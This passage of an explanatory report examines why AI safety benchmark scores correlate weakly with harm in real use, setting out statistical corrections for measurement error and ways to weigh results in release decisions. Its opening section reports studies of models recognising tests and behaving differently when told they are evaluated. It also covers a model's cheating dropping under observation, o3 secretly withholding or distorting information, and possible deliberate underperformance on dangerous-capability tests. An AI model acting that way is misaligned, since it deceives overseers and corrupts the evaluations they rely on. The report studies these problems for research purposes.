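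These percentages measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. To see whether models notice on their own, the researchers searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of the records from alignment tests and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. They also looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They found it in 62 to 76 per cent of the alignment-test records and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

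A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, but how much it matters has to be established for each test. For example, recognition probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts predicted so poorly, because those prompts come from real conversations.

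### What the model thinks the test is for

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they tested were worse at respecting warnings they came across during a long test task than in similar situations in real use. The gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the worry that models behave better when they know someone is watching.

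The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. But the purpose they inferred for the test seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, which gave them a reason to ignore a warning.

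The cases in which models guessed wrong may have been harder anyway, so these two figures alone don't show that the guess affected the success rate. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change the success rate. Telling them the right objective raised it substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

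A gap like this makes the test a bad estimate of how often models ignore warnings, but it affects comparisons between models only if its size varies between them. The gaps did vary considerably, yet OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from six models and the cases were only approximately matched.

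Another experiment suggests that models can differ sharply in how they react to being told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. This doubled the difference between the two models, from 23 to 46 points. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

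If the worst-behaved models are also the best at recognising a test and hiding their misbehaviour, the test can reverse the models' safety ranking. Imagine three models that misbehave in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of cases in real use. The first two behave the same way on the test, but the third recognises it and misbehaves in only 3 per cent of cases. The correlation between misbehaviour rates on the test and in real use is then −0.41.

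Similar doubts apply to safety training. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the model o3 secretly withheld or distorted information in 13 per cent of cases before training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. OpenAI warned that o3 might have improved partly because it had become better at recognising tests. A model could also deliberately perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible, and that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

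The problem is probably growing. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Replaying real conversations is only a partial remedy, because a capable model may notice inconsistent answers from a simulated tool. A test that matched real use for last year's models may therefore not match it for this year's.

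### Beginners in a laboratory

A model that gives the same answers in use as on a test can still do much less harm than its score suggests, because someone has to ask the right question, understand the answer and act on it. In 2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

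Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The team chose the models for their strong results on three biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

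The main measure was how many participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the people who had them, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. More people in the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that the models raise the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

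Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks overestimate how useful models are to beginners. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the participants with language models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models were also responsible for some failures, as they often gave wrong DNA sequences when participants asked for help with assembling DNA.

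None of this shows that the link between benchmark scores and risk is broken. Showing that would require comparing models with different scores, but the trial compares having these models with not having them, and participants could use any of the models and switch between them. Success rates can also be low even when a benchmark ranks models correctly. Suppose a beginner asks the right question 30 per cent of the time and successfully carries out a correct answer 50 per cent of the time. A model that answers 60 per cent of such questions correctly then leads to success in 9 per cent of cases, and one that answers 90 per cent correctly leads to success in 13.5 per cent.

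The trial was also too small for such a difficult task. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12.0 per cent without language models and 27.0 per cent with them, a 2.25-fold increase that falls within the interval for the main result. They clearly overestimated how many beginners would finish, but the trial can't show that they overestimated how much the models would help.

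## Which study designs and statistics separate the explanations?

The institute's correlation of 0.25 fits all four explanations, and further analysis of the same twenty pairs of figures will not distinguish between them. But the institute can vary one part of the study at a time and see whether the correlation changes, much as OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 on new conversations to separate two sources of error. The table shows what should happen to the correlation if only one explanation is true.

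| Change to the study | Random error | Systematic error | Choice of models, or safeguards | Broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More test items of the same kind | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Stays weak |
| More graded traffic | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Stays weak |
| More varied models | Rises | May rise | Rises if the models were too alike | Stays weak |
| A different judge | Changes only by chance | Rises or falls if the judge was at fault | Hardly changes | Stays weak |
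| A test more like real use | Hardly changes | Rises if the artificial setting was at fault | Rises if the new test includes the safeguards | Rises if the new test covers the harmful behaviour |

Adding more varied models raises the correlation if the original models were too alike, but it also does so if the scores were noisy, because a wider spread of models makes the scores more reliable. The institute should therefore reduce the noise before it adds models. Results from a more realistic test are also hard to interpret, because the test changes several things at once. The institute could first change only the setting, such as the tools and standing instructions, and then keep the setting and change the prompts.

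Switching to a new judge can also lower the correlation if the old judge graded both the test and the real conversations and its errors made the two sets of scores agree more closely.

### The noise-reduction test

Suppose the institute uses the 200-item test, which has a reliability of 0.67, and grades 10,000, then 100,000, then a million real replies per model. If harm is as common as in the earlier example, the reliability of the outcome measure rises from 0.20 to 0.71 to 0.96.

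| Replies graded per model | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.6 | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Both correlations grow by the same factor, about 2.2, because noise shrinks every true correlation in the same proportion. A rising correlation therefore shows only that the outcome measure was noisy and that there is some link. The level at which the correlation stops rising is more informative. If it levels off at 0.16, the noise left in the benchmark can't be lowering it much. Lengthening the test to 1,900 items would raise the correlation only to 0.19, compared with 0.57 if the true correlation were 0.6. The main cause must then be a biased instrument, the choice of models, the safeguards or a broken link.

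Twenty models are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.48 from one of 0.16, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.48 runs from 0.05 to 0.76. It would take about 63 models to distinguish them 80 per cent of the time, even with a million graded replies per model.

### Crossing items, wordings, judges and weeks

The noise-reduction test needs good reliability estimates. Rerunning a benchmark with the same judge doesn't provide them, because the judge's errors repeat. In a crossed design, the institute tests every model with several sets of items and several wordings, and every judge scores every reply. If each model had its own judge, nobody could separate the judge's strictness from the model's behaviour.

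The institute can then measure each source of error by comparing pairs of runs that have some conditions in common. Suppose the scores from a single run have a variance of 18.5 across models, and pairs of runs on different items have these covariances:

| What the two runs have in common | Covariance across models |
|---|---|
| Only the models | 9 |
| The wording | 11 |
| The judge | 12 |
| The wording and the judge | 14 |

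When two runs share only the models, only real differences between the models can make their results covary, so the covariance of 9 is the variance of those differences. Sharing the wording adds 2, and sharing the judge adds 3. The remaining 4.5 of the total variance comes from the choice of items and from chance in the replies. If runs that share both wording and judge had a covariance of 15 instead of 14, the extra 1 would come from particular combinations of wording and judge.

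The reliability of a single run is therefore 9 ÷ 18.5, or 0.49. Rerunning the test with the same wording and judge would have given an estimate of 14 ÷ 18.5, or 0.76. Averaging over three sets of items, three wordings and three judges cuts each error variance to a third and raises the reliability to 0.74.

Harm in real use varies from week to week, so the institute should also sample every model in the same several weeks. Suppose the variance in harmful replies per 100,000 is 25 from real differences between models, 10 from chance, and 15 from weekly fluctuations that differ between models. If all the replies come from one week, the reliability is 0.50. Spreading the same number of replies over four weeks raises it to 0.65 without any extra grading.

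The institute should choose its judges and prompt wordings before it sees the harm data. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI as a measuring tool in economics, cites a replication of labelling tasks from 21 published studies. The replication found that a few rephrased prompts were enough to make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

### Checking a random sample by hand

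Crossed replication averages out errors that differ between judges but not errors they all share. If judges erred independently, three would be enough to work out each one's error rate from how often they agree, without human labels. But Dell and Rambachan argue that we should expect AI models to share errors because they have similar designs and training data. They cite evidence that leading models fail on the same items and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

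Their preferred remedy is to have people label a random sample of the replies by a written standard, and use it to correct the judge:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

Suppose a judge marks 15 per cent of a model's 2,000 test replies as unsafe. People label 200 of those replies, and the judge's unsafe rate on the 200 is 4 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected rate of 11 per cent. The correction works however large the judge's bias is, because the bias is measured on this model's own replies.

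The correction turns a systematic error into a random one, which the institute can reduce with more labels or allow for with Spearman's formula, but the correction also increases the standard error. If the judge mislabels 8 per cent of replies, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.0 points, only slightly below the 2.2 points from the 200 human labels alone. If it mislabels 2 per cent, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any consistent human mistakes remain in the result.

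Harm is rare in real use, so a random sample of 200 conversations would almost certainly contain no harmful reply. Dell and Rambachan suggest sampling difficult cases more heavily, such as those on which several graders disagree, and weighting each case to correct for its higher chance of selection. Every reply must have some chance of selection, because a team that reads only replies containing words such as "poison" learns nothing about the judge's errors on the others.

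Medical researchers use the same design when both of their measures contain errors. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) describes a study of 10,335 mothers and their children in which a nurse checked the charts of 996 pairs. Of the children whom the electronic records listed as having asthma, only 57 per cent had it. Researchers can use such a sample to fill in plausible correct values for the unchecked cases many times, analyse each completed data set and combine the results.

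This method handles errors in both measures at once, even if one error causes another. But researchers need a good statistical model of the errors, and Shaw and Shepherd warn that a small sample may not be enough to build one.

### A second test form as an instrument

The slope of a regression estimates how many more harmful events go with each extra point on the benchmark. Noise in the event counts makes the slope less precise but doesn't shrink it on average, while noise in the scores shrinks it to the true slope multiplied by the scores' reliability.

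The institute can undo this by giving every model two forms of the test, A and B, with different items. It first predicts each model's score on form A from its score on form B. Only what the two forms have in common can enter the prediction, so the noise in form A drops out. It then regresses the event counts on the predicted scores. Economists call form B an instrument. The two steps amount to

slope = covariance of events and form B ÷ covariance of form A and form B

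Suppose true scores have a variance of 9, each form adds noise with a variance of 4.5, and each point of true score goes with 2 extra events. The covariance of events with either form is 2 × 9 = 18. An ordinary regression on form A divides this by the form's full variance of 13.5 and gives a slope of 1.33. The instrument method divides it by the covariance of the two forms, which is 9, and gives the correct slope of 2.

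Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, also swap the roles of the two forms and combine the results. When the outcome is also measured twice, they can estimate the true correlation. They applied this method to surveys of Caltech students and found that dislike of unknown odds and dislike of two-stage lotteries, which economists had treated as separate, were almost perfectly correlated.

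They also show that a noisy control variable can produce a false effect. In their simulation, a taste for risk leads people both to gamble and to take up dangerous sports, but gambling itself has no effect on sports. If noise makes up 30 per cent of the variance in the measure of risk-taking, controlling for that measure still leaves gambling with an apparent effect of 0.16. With 1,000 people, this false effect is highly statistically significant. Similarly, a safety benchmark could seem to predict harm among equally capable models just because the capability score was noisy, and adding more models to the study would make the false result look more certain.

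Many researchers rescale scores to a standard deviation of 1, but Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, show that the instrument method then corrects too much. In the example above, a model whose true score is one standard deviation higher has 6 more events. A regression on standardised scores gives 4.9, and the instrument method gives 7.3. Dividing 4.9 by the square root of the correlation between the forms, √0.67, gives the correct value of 6.

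This error can be large. Jerzak and Jessee used a four-question quiz on political knowledge to predict how strongly 3,059 Americans see voting as a duty. The slope was 0.42 without a correction, 1.14 with the usual instrumental-variable method and 0.62 with theirs.

The method removes noise that is independent between the forms. If one judge scores both forms, its errors still count as true differences. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had two AI raters, Haiku and Sonnet, score occupations, and used each rater's scores as an instrument for the other's. The main coefficient rose by 25 per cent, from 0.080 to 0.100, although the raters' disagreement implied a rise of only about 14 per cent. The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful for two models from the same company.

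### Adding noise on purpose

Simulation-extrapolation is useful when there is no formula for the effect of noise. Nab and Groenwold (2021) describe the steps in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. The researcher adds random noise to the scores, with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the variance of the noise already there. For each amount, the researcher repeats the analysis about 100 times and averages the results. The researcher then fits a curve through the averages and extends it back to the point where there would be no noise.

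In the example with a true slope of 2, the estimated slope is 1.33 with the original noise and falls to 1.14, 1.00, 0.89 and 0.80 as the researcher adds more. Extending a straight line through these five points back to zero noise gives a slope of about 1.56, and a quadratic curve gives about 1.80. Both are below 2 because the real curve is steeper near zero noise than either fit.

Nab and Groenwold found the same problem when they simulated a wide range of studies. Simulation-extrapolation had a median bias of −19.0 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals typically contained the true value only 85 per cent of the time. Regression calibration is a simpler method that divides the slope by the reliability. It is the better choice where both methods apply, because its median bias was 0.8 per cent and its 95 per cent intervals typically contained the true value 95 per cent of the time.

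Simulation-extrapolation can still help with rank correlations, or with judges whose mistakes depend on the kind of reply, as long as the researcher can simulate the error. For event counts, the institute could add noise by discarding half the conversations at random, which doubles the error variance of the harm rate. *A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* applies the technique to noise in both measures. The method removes only the kind of error the researcher simulates. If the judge scores some models too generously but the researcher simulates only the error from the choice of items, the judge's errors remain.

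### A joint model

All these corrections treat a model with three harmful events in 10,000 conversations like one with thirty in 100,000, although the second rate is far more certain. A joint statistical model can take this into account by describing how the test results and the event counts arise:

unsafe test replies ~ binomial(number of items, p), where log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + T

harmful events ~ Poisson(number of conversations × r), where log r = b + H

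T is an AI model's underlying tendency to fail the test, and H is its tendency to cause harm in use. Neither can be observed directly, so a computer program estimates both for all the AI models together, along with the correlation between T and H. It uses the binomial and Poisson distributions to account for how much each AI model's results vary by chance. This method works even when an AI model has no recorded events, and it can't produce a correlation above 1.

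To account for model families, the institute splits T and H into a part shared by all AI models in a family and a part specific to each model. It then estimates one correlation between families and one within them, as linguists do. It can also add terms for judges, wordings and weeks. If it knows what share of harmful requests the safeguards let through, it can add the logarithm of that share to the equation for r. If harmful events come in clusters, it can replace the Poisson distribution with one that allows more variation.

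The institute has to estimate the underlying trait and its relation to the outcome together, in one model. Some researchers first estimate the trait from the test alone, draw random plausible values for it, and then relate these values to the outcome. Jerzak and Jessee show that this adds noise instead of removing it. In the voting example, this method gave a slope of 0.20, while a joint model gave 0.67. They treat the joint model as the standard for judging other methods.

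A joint model removes random error from every source it includes. If the safeguard data are good, it also removes differences due to safeguards. It doesn't remove systematic error that it has no data on, such as a mistake that every judge makes. With only a few families, the answer will depend heavily on what the institute assumed before it saw the data.

### Ruling out a useful link

A small study with unreliable measures will usually find no significant correlation whether the link is strong or absent, so a non-significant result is weak evidence against a link, though researchers often read it as a sign that there is none. With twenty models, a correlation must reach 0.44 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.20, the expected observed correlation is 0.22, and about 85 per cent of such studies would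 find no significant correlation.

To show that a link is broken, the institute has to choose beforehand the smallest true correlation that would still be useful, then show that the true correlation is below it. Suppose it chooses 0.3. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to an observed correlation of 0.25, so the confidence interval for the observed correlation has to stay below 0.25. If the observed correlation is exactly zero, that takes about 60 models. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, noise would reduce 0.3 to 0.11, and the institute would need about 306 models.

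| Smallest useful true correlation | Models needed with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 | With 0.67 and 0.71 | With 0.7 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 33 | 111 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 91 | 306 |
| 0.2 | 134 | 203 | 687 |

These numbers are optimistic. Even if there is no link, the observed correlation will be above zero half the time, and the study will then fail to exclude the bound. A study needs about 120 models, instead of 60, for an 80 per cent chance of excluding 0.3. The calculation also assumes that the reliabilities are known and the models are unrelated.

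With twenty models and an observed correlation of zero, the institute could exclude true correlations above 0.52 if the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.8. If they were 0.7 and 0.2, it could not exclude even a perfect correlation. Anyone who claims from twenty models that a benchmark is unrelated to harm needs very reliable measurements or another kind of evidence.

### Changing the model instead of comparing models

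An intervention can provide that evidence without hundreds of models. A developer takes one model, trains a copy to improve the property the benchmark measures, and randomly assigns users to the original or the copy. The two versions then have the same kinds of users and the same safeguards, and they come from the same model family, so if the copy causes less harm than the original, by more than chance would explain, the training caused the difference.

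The precision of this comparison depends on traffic. Suppose the original gives 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and the copy gives 5. If harmful replies occur independently, the developer needs to grade about 470,000 replies from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Randomisation doesn't remove the grader's bias, which matters if the training changed the style of the replies, so the people who check flagged replies should not know which version wrote them.

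If the score improves and harm stays the same, the property may be irrelevant to harm, or the copy may have learned to pass the test without acquiring the property. A second test of the same property in a different format helps separate these explanations. If the copy does better only on the test it trained for, the training failed and the experiment provides little evidence about the link. If it does better on both and a large sample shows no change in harm, a broken link becomes much more likely, though the copy may instead have become better at recognising tests, as OpenAI suspected of o3.

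Even if harm falls, the property might not be the reason, because training rarely changes only one thing. A copy that refuses more weapons requests may have become more cautious in general. The developer could make several copies by different methods and check whether harm changes with the test score across all of them. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) compare versions of a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. One version learned from the original data, others from data with equal numbers of men and women, and another from data without words such as "he" and "she".

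Deliberately releasing a less safe copy would be wrong, so the experiment should compare the current model with one the developer expects to be safer. To test for dangerous behaviour, the developer can replay recorded conversations through both versions instead of giving either to users.

A correlation across models tests whether benchmark scores predict harm, while an intervention tests whether fixing the measured fault reduces it. Training against a fault may reduce harm in every model even if the scores don't rank companies by harm, because the companies' users and safeguards differ. A benchmark can also predict harm without measuring its cause. For example, careless developers may produce models that do badly on a privacy test and also neglect medical safety. The test would then help a regulator spot dangerous models, but training a model to pass it would not make its medical advice safer.

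### Nineteen language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tried some of these changes on 19 language models from before ChatGPT, such as BERT and GPT-2. They tested whether measures of bias inside a model predict bias in tasks such as detecting hate speech or finishing a sentence. These tasks are still tests, so the study is only a rough parallel to the relationship between benchmark scores and harm in use.

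For each measure, the researchers calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, such as Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. They then correlated these variances across models. Of the 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment, 13 were negative, so a model that scored as fair on internal measures was often no fairer in its behaviour.

One reason for the weak correlation was that the measures were based on different definitions of bias. An internal measure called CEAT compares how closely a model associates each group with pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the tasks concern toxic language. When Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's word lists with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words, the correlation for gender between CEAT and toxicity in sentences the model completed rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

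This result needs some caution because it is the largest of nine changes in correlation and each of its correlations rests on 12 models. The researchers left out seven other models because their training didn't suit the sentence task. The 95 per cent intervals run from −0.41 to 0.70 before the change and from 0.70 to 0.97 after it. The average correlation between CEAT and the toxicity measures rose from 0.11 to 0.39, and none of the nine correlations fell.

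Reduced noise is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because it should also have strengthened the correlation between CEAT and the sentiment of the finished sentences. With the toxic words, that correlation fell from 0.67 to −0.18 for race and from −0.03 to −0.46 for gender, though it rose from −0.42 to 0.38 for religion. The new lists seem to have made CEAT a better measure of one outcome but, for race and gender, a worse measure of sentiment. In the table of predictions, this corresponds to making the test more like the outcome.

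Other changes had less effect. For race, the researchers correlated StereoSet, a measure of stereotypes, with a classifier's rating of how respectfully the models wrote about each group. Restricting both to the same four groups raised the correlation from −0.08 to 0.19. With 12 models, the interval around 0.19 runs from −0.43 to 0.69, so the result is compatible with both no link and a strong one.

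Cao and colleagues also report correcting for "noise" in the test data, but most of this was systematic error in the sense used here. Some prompts about religion contained toxic or stereotyped text, which made the replies about certain groups more toxic in every run. Removing these prompts raised the correlation between CEAT and sentiment from −0.42 to 0.11. The paper also reports an increase to 0.10 for stereotypes, but its table gives 0.10 as the original value.

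The researchers showed that the results depend on the settings. When they raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of negative sentences it wrote in response to five prompts about Islam rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. However, they did not estimate the reliability of any measure, so we can't tell how much noise contributed to the correlations that stayed weak. Generating a fresh set of sentences from each of the 12 models would have been an easy way to start.

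Orgad and Belinkov give an even clearer example of a correlation that depends on the choice of test items. They checked whether their program, which labels people by occupation, favoured women in occupations where most of the training examples were women. One measure of bias was the gap between women and men in precision, which is the share of people labelled as nurses, for example, who really are nurses. Across occupations, this gap correlated with the share of women in the training data at 0.71. When the researchers balanced the test set so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation became −0.80 if they repeated examples and −0.89 if they removed some.

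The program was the same each time. Precision depends on how common nurses are among the women and men in the test set, so a set with many female nurses makes the program look more precise for women. The gap in the share of real nurses that the program finds doesn't depend on this balance, and the correlation for that gap barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.75. More items with the original balance would have narrowed the uncertainty around the misleading 0.71.

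The choice of bias test probably still matters for current chatbots, given how weakly the bias benchmarks correlated in Desai and colleagues' comparison.

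## What can a release decision take from a weakly correlated benchmark?

A regulator deciding whether to approve a new model can't wait for researchers to explain the weak correlation. It has one noisy benchmark score and a rough estimate of how such scores relate to harm.

### The correlation a decision needs

Take the version of the twenty-model study with 200 prompts and 10,000 conversations per model, where the reliabilities are 0.7 for the scores and 0.2 for the event counts. Correcting the observed 0.25 for both gives 0.67, but the regulator has only the noisy score, so it should correct only for the noise in the counts:

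0.25 ÷ √0.2 ≈ 0.56

Personnel psychologists call a correlation corrected in this way operational validity. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) describes it as the correlation between a hiring test as employers use it and job performance measured without error. If the people in the study varied less than the applicants, psychologists also correct for range restriction. The size of the correction for noise depends on how reliable supervisors' ratings of performance are. Oh and Le give an example in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, where correcting for a rating reliability of 0.25 raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.60. They think reliability is actually between 0.50 and 0.60, which would give a corrected correlation of only about 0.40.

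The institute's estimate of 0.56 is just as sensitive to the assumed reliability of 0.2, and twenty models are too few to establish that reliability. Even if 0.2 is right, the 95 per cent interval for the estimate runs from −0.48 to above 1.

Overcorrection has misled psychologists before. A widely cited 1998 review put the operational validity of intelligence tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put it at 0.31 and argue that earlier reviewers had corrected too much for range restriction. A newer analysis they cite, of 113 studies from this century, gives 0.23. Sackett and colleagues recommend erring towards an underestimate. For example, if there are two estimates of the outcome's reliability, the higher one is the cautious choice because it leads to a smaller correction.

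### What the correlation means for one model

Suppose that scores and risk both follow a bell curve, and that a model's score is z standard deviations on the safe side of the average. Then

chance of above-average risk = Φ(−z × r ÷ √(1 − r²))

where r is the operational validity and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. Take a model with z = 1.75, which is a safer score than about 96 per cent of models get. It has a 12 per cent chance of above-average risk if the validity is 0.56, and a 33 per cent chance if it is 0.25. Using the fully corrected 0.67 would give 6 per cent, half of what it should be. At the bottom of the interval, −0.48, the chance would be 83 per cent.

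Most scores are less extreme. A model that scores half a standard deviation safer than average has a 37 per cent chance of above-average risk if the benchmark's validity is 0.56, and a 45 per cent chance if it is 0.25, so the regulator learns little from its score in either case.

A regulator who underestimates a benchmark's validity will be too suspicious of good scores but also too little worried by bad ones, so a low estimate isn't always the cautious choice. A model that scores 1.75 standard deviations on the unsafe side of the average has an 88 per cent chance of above-average risk if the validity is 0.56, but only a 67 per cent chance if it is 0.25.

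A weak correlation is more useful for choosing among many models than for judging one. Oh and Le point out that the benefit of selection depends on the benchmark's validity, not its square. Suppose harm rates average 10 per 100,000 replies, with a standard deviation of 5, and only the best-scoring tenth of models are released. The average harm rate of the released models would be 1.2 with a perfect test, 5.1 with a validity of 0.56, and 7.8 with a validity of 0.25. The benchmark with a validity of 0.25 achieves a quarter of the possible reduction, although it accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance in risk.

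### More items, better data or a new test

If the benchmark is noisy, more items make the regulator's own score more accurate. Lengthening the test from 200 to about 770 items raises its reliability to 0.9 and its operational validity from 0.56 to 0.63. The chance that the model scoring 1.75 has above-average risk then falls from 12 to 8 per cent. If the operational validity is really 0.25, the longer test lowers that chance only from 33 to 30 per cent.

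Grading more real conversations reduces the noise in the outcome measure. This helps the regulator find out whether the validity is closer to 0.56 or 0.25, and so whether a longer test is worth paying for, but it doesn't make any model's score a better guide to its risk. To estimate the validity well, the regulator also needs more models. If the validity is 0.56, an estimate from twenty models with a million graded replies each would typically still have an interval from about 0.14 to 0.81.

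A new test is worth the expense if the old one measures something irrelevant to harm. If the old test just has the wrong mix of requests, weighting them by how common they are in deployment may be enough. The institute can try new tests on the old models, as long as they are still available, and reuse the existing harm data. But if it tries ten tests unrelated to harm on twenty models, the best of them will typically correlate with the event counts at about 0.35 by chance, higher than the old test's 0.25. The institute therefore has to check the best test on other models.

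Systematic faults need more specific repairs. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures against them. For example, limiting how often developers can run a test reduces the risk that they will tune their models to it. The researchers estimated by judgment how much each measure helps. When five of them separately scored the bias benchmark BBQ, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The list is useful for finding faults, but a benchmark with none of them may still not predict harm.

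### Rare disasters

These probabilities don't apply to catastrophes, because the correlation comes from events common enough to count. Suppose that one of the twenty models helps with an attack that kills a thousand people, and that the institute weights events by severity. That model then accounts for nearly all the harm, so the correlation depends almost entirely on its score. The correlation is about 0.40 if the score was 1.75 standard deviations on the unsafe side of the mean, about 0 if it was average, and about −0.40 if it was equally far on the safe side.

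Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a test can show about rare harm. The method doesn't use a correlation. It compares the hypothesis that a model fails at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. The table applies this method to a test with 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench collection, and assumes that both hypotheses are equally likely before the test.

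| Failure rate under the worse hypothesis | Chance of the worse hypothesis after no failures | After exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |

A clean result is strong evidence about common failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, even a single failure favors the safer hypothesis, because a model of the worse kind would be expected to fail about five times. At that rate, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. At 1 in 100,000, a clean result provides almost no evidence, and it would take about 460,000 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds of the worse hypothesis tenfold. These are failure rates on the test prompts, so the conclusion applies to real use only if the prompts resemble real requests.

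A failure can also show that the model is able to do the dangerous thing. Suppose a tester reproduces a dangerous reply using a method that gives a false alarm one time in twenty. By Kaur's formula, the odds that the model is capable of it rise twentyfold, while a clean result leaves them almost unchanged. A benchmark can therefore reveal a dangerous ability even if its scores are useless for ranking models. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, the developer has a reason to add safeguards whatever the correlation is.

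A test can find only the failures that somebody thought to look for. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81 per cent cover only known risks defined in advance. Only 34 per cent include a statement of the risks they leave out.

When harm is rare, a more skilful search can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign of attacks that would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, as much as after 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If a campaign would instead succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, even five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. But testers can learn these percentages only by trying the campaign on models they already know to be safe or dangerous,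 such as ones they have trained to misbehave.

### How much weight before validation?

If nobody can explain the weak correlation before the release date, the regulator can keep using the score with a wide margin of uncertainty. Or it can refuse to count a good score as evidence of safety until someone shows that the benchmark predicts harm.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) defends a limited version of the first policy. It argues that a test that hasn't been validated against known answers can still help compare models if it is repeatable, stress-tested and reported with its uncertainty. But its scores don't certify that a model is safe to deploy. Kaur also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and wants testers to state which claims each result supports.

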